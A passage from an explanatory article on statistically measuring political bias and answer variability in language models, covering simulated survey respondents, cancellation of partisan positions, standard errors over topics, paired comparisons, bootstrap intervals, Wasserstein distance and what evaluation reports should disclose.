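The scoring formula probably explains much of the +15.5. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal trait, with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" as a conservative one, with a weight of −1. Suppose a judge gives a balanced text 18 for nuance, 5 for certainty and 10 for everything else. The text scores 8 × 0.875 + 5 = +12 without taking any liberal position.

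For the same reason, +15.5 may be the wrong neutral point for a blunt model. In the trait table, Grok averages 17.87 for moral certainty and 10.16 for nuance. A text with those two ratings and 10 for everything else would score about −7.7, almost exactly Grok's mean. But Grok's overall score in the trait table is −17.84, so the other eight traits contribute about −10, which suggests some conservative lean beyond its assertive style.

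The paper's text also gives a third overall score for Grok, −22.7. With the same standard deviation, a mean of −17.84 would have a p-value of about 0.02, so even the lack of statistical significance depends on which published figure one uses.

### Simulated survey answers with too little variation

Asking models to imitate survey respondents provides a clearer test of divergence, because researchers can compare both the average and the spread of the answers with those of real people. They give the model a profile of a person, with details such as age, education and party, and ask it to answer as that person would.

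In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate 7,530 participants in US election surveys and rate its feelings toward social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings resembled the human ones, but the simulated answers varied too little. Someone who used them to plan a survey could recruit far too few people. The researchers calculated how many people a study would need to detect a change since 2012 in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. They got 33 from the simulated data and almost ten times as many from the human data. The smaller standard deviation in the simulated data (16.1 instead of 31.4) accounts for a factor of 3.8. The rest of the difference arises because the simulated answers exaggerated the change.

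Results for newer models are more mixed. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, had four models imitate more than 10,000 Europeans answering questions about AI. The table covers two of their indexes, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The error in the average is the simulated average minus the human average, and the spread ratio is the simulated standard deviation divided by the human standard deviation.

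| Model | General attitudes: error in average | Spread ratio | Effects on work: error in average | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.01 | 0.78 | +0.15 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 | 0.85 | +0.07 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.07 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.18 | 1.33 | −0.42 | 0.97 |

On general attitudes, Gemini's average almost exactly matches the human average, but its spread is 22% too small. On effects at work, Grok's spread is within 3% of the human spread, but its average is far too low. Grok's answers on general attitudes vary more than people's do, so language models do not always show too little variation.

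We should expect any method that predicts a typical answer to narrow the spread somewhat. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also trained conventional statistical models on the real answers. Those models matched the human averages almost exactly, but their predictions had only about half the human standard deviation. If people's profiles explain a quarter of the variance in their answers, the best single predictions for each profile will together have a quarter of the variance, and so half the standard deviation. The rest of the variation is among people with the same profile, and a single prediction per profile leaves it out.

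In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured these two kinds of variation separately. They built 14,000 profiles from participants in the European Social Survey and had two models answer 15 questions for each profile. The figures below are shares of the total variance in people's answers.

| Source of answers | Variance explained by the profile | Remaining variance | Total |
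|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Gemini's answers differ far too much between profiles and far too little among people with similar profiles. Its total variance looks fairly realistic only because these two errors partly cancel out. On six of the 15 questions, including three about trust in other people, its answers varied more overall than the human answers did.

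The averages were also unreliable, off by a mean of 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini across the 15 questions. Bisbee and colleagues' finding that simulated averages resemble human ones therefore doesn't hold for every newer model and survey.

The same exaggeration of group differences appears in US data. Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested two Claude and two Llama models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). Political views explained about 10% of the variance in people's answers about gender roles, but 60–69% of the variance in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

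Part of the problem is that the models are asked for a single answer. When Chen and colleagues instead asked them how probable each answer was, the distributions were much closer to the human ones. On the US questions, the divergence from the human distribution was 0.011–0.023 with this method and 0.056–0.090 with single answers, where 0 is a perfect match. A model that assigns an answer a 60% probability for a certain kind of person may choose it nearly every time, so the other 40% mostly disappears from the results.

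In three of the four datasets analyzed in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), the models' typical standard deviation was only 49–63% of the human one. In the fourth, which had answers from the older GPT-3, it was 99%. The paper also used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice. Of the variance in the differences between each person's answers and the average answer to each question, 61% persisted from one occasion to the next, so most of it was real, lasting disagreement rather than noise such as mood or careless clicking.

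Widening the spread doesn't necessarily make individual predictions more accurate. Extra training on people's earlier answers raised GPT-4.1's spread from 63% to 93% of the human figure, but the model became worse at predicting how a particular person would answer a particular question. As Ahn and colleagues point out, shuffling the predictions for a question among the participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged but assign answers to the wrong people.

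The problem also appears outside opinion surveys. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Korean shoppers buying instant noodles. Some models matched the average purchase well, but a simple baseline that ignored the differences between experimental conditions came closer to the human distributions than they did.

### Which explanations the evidence supports

A model's average can be near zero while its spread is wide because opposite positions cancel out. Average and spread may also diverge because training narrows the model's answers, because small changes to the prompt shift them, or because the model refuses some topics more than others. Cancellation has the most direct evidence, since researchers can see it in the positions on individual topics.

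In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with US legislators, judges and voters. They conclude that the models appear moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different topics offset each other. For example, Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing.

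The models' liberal and conservative positions only partly cancel out, however. Roughly half of their positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, while about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. On survey questions, every model was on the Democratic side overall. Most looked moderate only when compared with the votes of legislators and judges.

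Aldahoul and colleagues measured inconsistency by coding 46 survey answers as +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal, then calculating the variance. The average variance was 0.60 for the models, compared with 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. With this coding, the variance depends only on how lopsided the answers are. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers are on one side, and 0.79 means that about 73% are. The measure can't distinguish a model with strong positions on both sides from one with mild positions on both sides, so the results for individual issues are better evidence of cancellation.

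The same problem affects Aldahoul and colleagues' evidence about training. In their comparison, three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the versions trained to follow instructions leaned clearly left and had a lower variance. They suggest that training both shifts the models and makes their positions more coherent. But when every answer is +1 or −1, moving from an even split to 82% liberal automatically lowers the variance from 1 to about 0.6, so the lower variance is not evidence of a separate change.

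Other evidence on the effect of training is mixed. In *PoliticsBench*, the instruction-tuned Qwen model varied more than the one labeled "base", and extra training on human answers widened GPT-4.1's spread. Suchecki and Florès cite earlier experiments in which training on human feedback made outputs less diverse, but they don't claim that it caused the narrow spread in their own results. Training can clearly change the spread, but there is little evidence that it generally narrows the spread of political answers.

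Sensitivity to the prompt adds spread, especially in small models. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) found that small and medium-sized models gave inconsistent answers to the same policy statement. Larger models were somewhat more reliable, but their answers still varied, particularly when the researchers negated the statement or changed the instructions. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, the base version of Mistral Nemo supported every proposal when "Support" was the first option and opposed every proposal when "Oppose" was first. Its average support across both orders is zero, and its standard deviation is 1, the highest possible. The researchers excluded the model from their comparison.

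The other models were steadier, but not completely stable. When Aldahoul and colleagues changed the wording of the instruction, agreement with the original answers was about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa. If a model supports about half of the proposals and opposes the rest, a kappa of 0.7 means about 15% of its answers changed.

The type of task can also change how consistent a model looks. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examined values and personality rather than politics. Eight models gave similar answers to questionnaire items about the same trait. This consistency weakened when the researchers reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, and it disappeared when they measured how likely the models were to produce various replies to everyday requests. A political questionnaire may similarly underestimate how much a model's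 answers vary in ordinary conversations, though the study did not test this.

Uneven refusals can distort both the average and the spread. Suppose Split refuses four of the five topics on which it would have scored −0.8. If the researcher drops the refusals, Split's average rises from 0 to +0.53 and its standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.60. Refusals were common in the Oversight Board's tests, but they can't explain the missing variation in the European survey simulation. There, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to give a usable answer to only 18 of 210,000 questions, and GPT-5-mini to only one.

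## How to compare models on both measures

Two models' averages or spreads can differ because of the topics a researcher chose or because of chance in the answers. Before ranking models, a researcher therefore has to estimate how much each number would change if someone repeated the study.

### The error from having few topics

Grok's standard error in *PoliticsBench* came from one score per scenario. When a study has T topics and R runs on each, the standard error of the average combines the variance between topics with the run-to-run variance within them:

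standard error = √(topic variance / T + within-topic variance / (T × R))

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for tests of language models, with test questions in place of topics.

Suppose a model's topic averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and its answers on any one topic have a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Topics | Runs per topic | Total answers | Standard error |
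|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 0.176 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 0.153 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 0.151 |
| 110 | 1 | 110 | 0.056 |

With 11 topics and 1,000 runs per topic, the two terms under the square root are 0.25 / 11 = 0.023 and 0.09 / 11,000 = 0.000008, so almost all of the error comes from having few topics. Asking about 110 topics once each requires 110 answers instead of 11,000 and cuts the error to just over a third of its previous size.

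Repeated runs help less when more of the total variance lies between topics. Here that share is 74%, so even unlimited runs would cut the standard error by only 14% compared with a single run. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found shares of 59–95% on a programming test, depending on the model. At those shares, unlimited runs would cut the standard error by between 3% and 23%.

Treating all 11,000 answers as independent is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of √(0.34 / 11,000) = 0.006, which is about 27 times too small. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for the similarity of answers within a group. The clustered error was 1.9 times the naive one on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions per passage. A study that asks about the same political topics in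 five languages has the same problem.

Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. In one of Miller's examples, lowering it from 1 to 0 triples the variance between questions, which more runs can't reduce.

With few topics, the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side is also too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulated tests of 100 right-or-wrong questions, such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For an average over 11 topics, the standard remedy is to use 2.23 standard errors, from the t-distribution, which widens the interval in the example from ±0.30 to ±0.34.

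### Topics as a sample or as the whole subject

The standard error of 0.15 applies if the 11 topics are a sample from a larger set of contested topics. If only these 11 topics are of interest, choosing them adds no error, so the first term drops out and the standard error falls to √(0.09 / 11,000) = 0.003.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction for ordinary tests, separating accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Among the 22 models NIST compared, some pairs could differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

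Which standard error to use depends on the claim. A study of how chatbots answer one voting guide before one election can treat the guide's questions as the full set of interest. A study that claims "this model is positive about contested issues" is generalizing beyond the topics it tested, so it has to treat them as a sample. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving test with published questions as a rare case in which only the listed questions matter.

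Researchers seldom draw political topics at random. They choose prominent ones, or ones on which they expect bias, and a standard error doesn't account for the effect of that choice.

Researchers also have to decide whether to treat the scorers as a sample or as fixed. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, treats rating prompts and runs as samples but allows either choice for the rating models. If a study uses three judges and treats them as fixed, its results apply only to those three.

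### Comparing models topic by topic

Topics differ so much in tone that they can hide a consistent difference between models. The invented scores below are for two models that answered the same prompts.

| Topic | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Minimum wage | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| School vouchers | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Border wall | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
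| Death penalty | −0.7 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Mean | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| Standard deviation (dividing by four) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Model B scored higher on every topic, by an average of 0.18. Calculating the difference on each topic and then averaging gives a standard error of 0.08 / √5 = 0.04 and a 95% interval from about +0.08 to +0.28. If a researcher compares only the two models' averages, the standard error of the difference is √((0.45² + 0.43²) / 5) = 0.28, and a difference of 0.18 could easily be chance.

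This is a paired comparison. It is more precise because it removes whatever the two models have in common:

variance of the differences = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The two models in the table are unusually alike, with a correlation of 0.98. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing would halve the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half. The same slip makes its estimate of 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points too high, and the corrected figure is about 727.)

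Miller also gives a formula for planning a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many topics:

topics = 7.85 × (variance of the true topic differences + within-topic variance of A / R + within-topic variance of B / R) / d²

Suppose both models have the standard deviations from the earlier example (0.5 between topics and 0.3 within them), and their topic averages have a correlation of 0.9. With ten runs per topic, detecting a difference of 0.1 then takes about 54 topics if both models answer about the same ones, compared with about 407 per model if they answer about different ones.

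Extra runs are more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the topic variance but not the run-to-run variance. For the same two models on 11 topics, the standard error of the difference is 0.145 with one run, 0.079 with ten and 0.068 with 1,000. Even 0.068 is larger than the range of 0.05 in the averages for headlines about Pakistan, although the actual error there can't be calculated because nobody has published the topic differences.

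Wang measured these effects on real tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the problems and averaging repeated answers lowered this threshold to 2–4 points. All of Wang's tests use questions with correct answers, so the gain for political sentiment could be smaller or larger.

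Refusals complicate pairing. If one model refuses to answer questions about the death penalty, you can't calculate a difference for that topic, so the comparison covers only the topics that both models answered.

Pairing also requires the same scorer for both models, because otherwise a difference between their results may come from the scoring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) allows prompts to differ between models for some purposes but says that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies), is mainly about tests of ability, but the same reason applies here.

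Even a shared scorer can favor one model's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges reduces this error, not adding test items. Suppose a judge's favoritism toward a model has a standard deviation of 0.05. With one judge, this alone contributes 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07 to the standard error of the difference between two models, so a gap of less than about 0.14 could come entirely from the judge, however many topics the study has.

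Results for individual topics are noisier than the overall average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a language-model judge on identical responses moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. To identify the topics on which two models differ, a researcher should have the judge score each answer more than once.

### Uncertainty about the spread

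The spread also needs an error estimate, since it is often less certain than readers might expect. If 11 topic averages follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.35 to 0.88. With 100 topics and the same standard deviation, the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.58.

Sentiment scores often don't follow a bell curve, and many polarization formulas have no simple standard error, but the bootstrap works for almost any formula. The researcher draws 11 topics at random from the original 11, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers on each one, and calculates the spread. After repeating this perhaps 10,000 times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. To compare two models, the researcher draws the same topics for both and records the difference between their spreads each time.

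The draws must be of topics, because drawing from 11,000 individual answers would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent and make the interval far too narrow.

Resampling can't make up for a short list of topics. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for averages were also too narrow in small tests. Intervals for spreads can also mislead when one topic accounts for most of the variation. About 35% of resamples from 11 topics leave out any given topic, so the results may fall into two groups, with and without the unusual topic. In that case, reporting the spread with and without that topic is more informative than giving an interval.

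Run-to-run noise inflates the measured variation between topics, so it can create a false difference between models. Suppose two models have the same true topic standard deviation of 0.2, but their run-to-run standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.6. With five runs per topic, the observed standard deviations of their topic averages would be about 0.20 and 0.33, and the less consistent model would falsely seem to vary much more between topics.

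To correct for the inflation, the researcher computes the within-topic variance with R − 1 as the divisor, divides it by R, and subtracts the result. If the difference is negative, there is no detectable variation between topics. A bootstrap doesn't remove the inflation, so the researcher has to apply the correction in every resample.

Adding topics doesn't solve this problem, because every topic average contains the same amount of noise. Wang tested the correction on mathematics problems with five answers each. Without the correction, the estimated variance between questions in a paired comparison was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The correction requires more than one run per topic, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* used three runs.

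Separating the two variances can reveal a difference that the average doesn't show. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but their results on each question were fairly consistent. On problems about logical fallacies, results varied less from question to question but were less consistent on any one question.

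### Comparing whole distributions

Two models' scores can have the same mean and standard deviation even when their answers are very different. Sets A and B from the discussion of polarization both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, but every score in set A is either positive or negative, while eight of the ten in set B are zero.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the scores in one set would have to move, on average, to match the other set. If both sets have the same number of scores, a researcher can calculate it by sorting each set from lowest to highest, pairing the scores by rank, and averaging the distances between paired scores.

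| | Lowest score | Next four | Next four | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Set B | −0.894 | 0 | 0 | +0.894 | 0 |
| Distance | 0.494 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.494 | 0.42 |

The distance of 0.42 is large for two sets with the same mean. The distance between two sets of scores is never smaller than the difference between their means, and it equals that difference if one model's scores are at least as high as the other's at every rank. A distance well above the difference in means therefore shows that the distributions differ in shape or spread.

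Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this distance in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* to test whether changing one word in a prompt changes the sentiment of the text that follows. They had GPT-2, an early language model, write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 of the same sentence about an accountant. The continuations about the baker were generally more positive. The distance was 0.13 on a sentiment scale from 0 to 1, or 0.26 on a scale from −1 to +1.

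They could have compared the shares of positive continuations, but those shares depend on where "positive" begins. For scores from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the average gap over every possible cutoff:

distance = average over all cutoffs of |share of A above the cutoff − share of B above the cutoff|

Combining all topics before calculating the distance can hide complete disagreement between models. If one model scores +0.8 on gun control and −0.8 on school vouchers, and another scores the reverse, their combined distributions are identical and the distance is zero. Calculating the distance for each topic and then averaging gives 1.6. Huang and colleagues report both kinds of measure. One averages the distances for matched prompts, and the other compares all texts about one group with the texts about all groups combined.

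Random variation between runs inflates the measured distance between two models, because distance can't be negative. With one answer per topic and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3, two identical models would have an average distance of about 0.34 per topic if their scores followed a bell curve. Researchers can find the right baseline by randomly splitting one model's answers in half and measuring the distance between the halves.

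A distance of zero isn't always desirable, because a model could reach it by ignoring the friend's occupation and treating bakers and accountants identically. When Huang and colleagues trained models to reduce the distance, the text also became less relevant to the prompt. In one case, the share of continuations that counted as similar in meaning to the prompt fell from 17.9% to 5.9%.

### One score for direction and consistency

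Some researchers combine the average and the variability into one number. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, did this for 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024. They asked survey questions about the US presidential race, immigration, abortion and which party handles various issues better. Each model received each question ten times, at a temperature of 1 where the developer allowed it, and the researchers coded each answer as pro-Democratic, neutral or pro-Republican. Their entropy-weighted bias score has two parts:

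direction = (pro-Democratic answers − pro-Republican answers) / all answers

weighted score = direction × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3)

Entropy can't exceed log₂ 3 with three categories, or 1 with the two options in the presidential questions. The score therefore keeps its full size for a perfectly consistent model and shrinks toward zero as the answers become more mixed. The paper omits the minus sign from its entropy formula, which would give inconsistent models higher scores, but the range it gives for entropy shows this is a misprint.

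Forty-one models gave enough valid answers to be scored. The scores ranged from −0.39 for Gemma 2 27B to 1.00 for Claude 3 Sonnet and InternLM2.5-20B, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Peng and colleagues classified 12 models as center-right, 19 as center-left and 10 as left-leaning. They counted a score of exactly 0, which is neutral, as center-left.

The score makes it easy to sort a long list of models. Values near 1 or −1 are also easy to interpret, because a model gets them only if its answers are both one-sided and consistent. For a single set of answers with three categories, a score above 0.5 requires at least about 84% of the answers to be pro-Democratic. Scores closer to 0 are harder to interpret, as these invented sets of answers show.

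| Pro-Democratic / neutral / pro-Republican | Direction | Entropy | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 70% / 0% / 30% | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Two of these models score 0.18, but one never gives a pro-Republican answer and the other gives one 30% of the time. On a question with two options, the same 70–30 split would score 0.05 because the maximum entropy is lower.

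The weighting also doesn't solve the problem Peng and colleagues introduced it to address. They point out that a model can look neutral if only direction is measured, because its opposing answers cancel out. But when direction is zero, multiplying it by any weight still gives zero, and when it is small, the penalty for inconsistency makes it smaller. They acknowledge that a score near zero can mean either neutrality or inconsistency. Reporting direction and entropy in separate columns would distinguish the two and take up little more space.

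A score of 1.00 also doesn't show how many questions a model answered. Models answered 66% of the questions on average, even though the researchers tried a second prompt designed to get around refusals. Open models answered 76% and closed models answered 45%.

### What a comparison must report

Published test results often lack the details needed to interpret them. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group that documents how people evaluate AI models, lists prompts, sampling settings and the scope of a result among the details routinely missing. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, asks for most of the items below. The table adapts them to political sentiment.

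| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text in every wording and language, how the researchers chose the topics, and which side of each counts as positive |
| Model | The exact version, system prompt, and whether memory or web search was on |
| Dates | When the researchers collected the answers, since a developer can change a model without changing its name |
| Sampling | The temperature and the number of runs per prompt |
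| Refusals | The number for each model and topic, what counted as a refusal, and how it affected the scores |
| Scorer | Its version and full instructions, the neutral point, and its agreement with human ratings |
| Spread | The formula, what varied, and any correction for run-to-run noise |
| Results | The average, spread and number of answers for each topic, with intervals for the overall figures and for differences between models |

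ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their ties to the developers whose models they test.

Once prompts are public, a developer can train a model to give balanced answers to those prompts without changing how it treats other topics. ISED suggests keeping part of a test private for this reason. A researcher could publish most of the topics and hold back a comparable set, then check whether later models do equally well on both.

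The most useful release for the published topics is a file that lists every answer with its score, topic, prompt wording and run. Readers can then recalculate the results using another definition of polarization or another way to count refusals.
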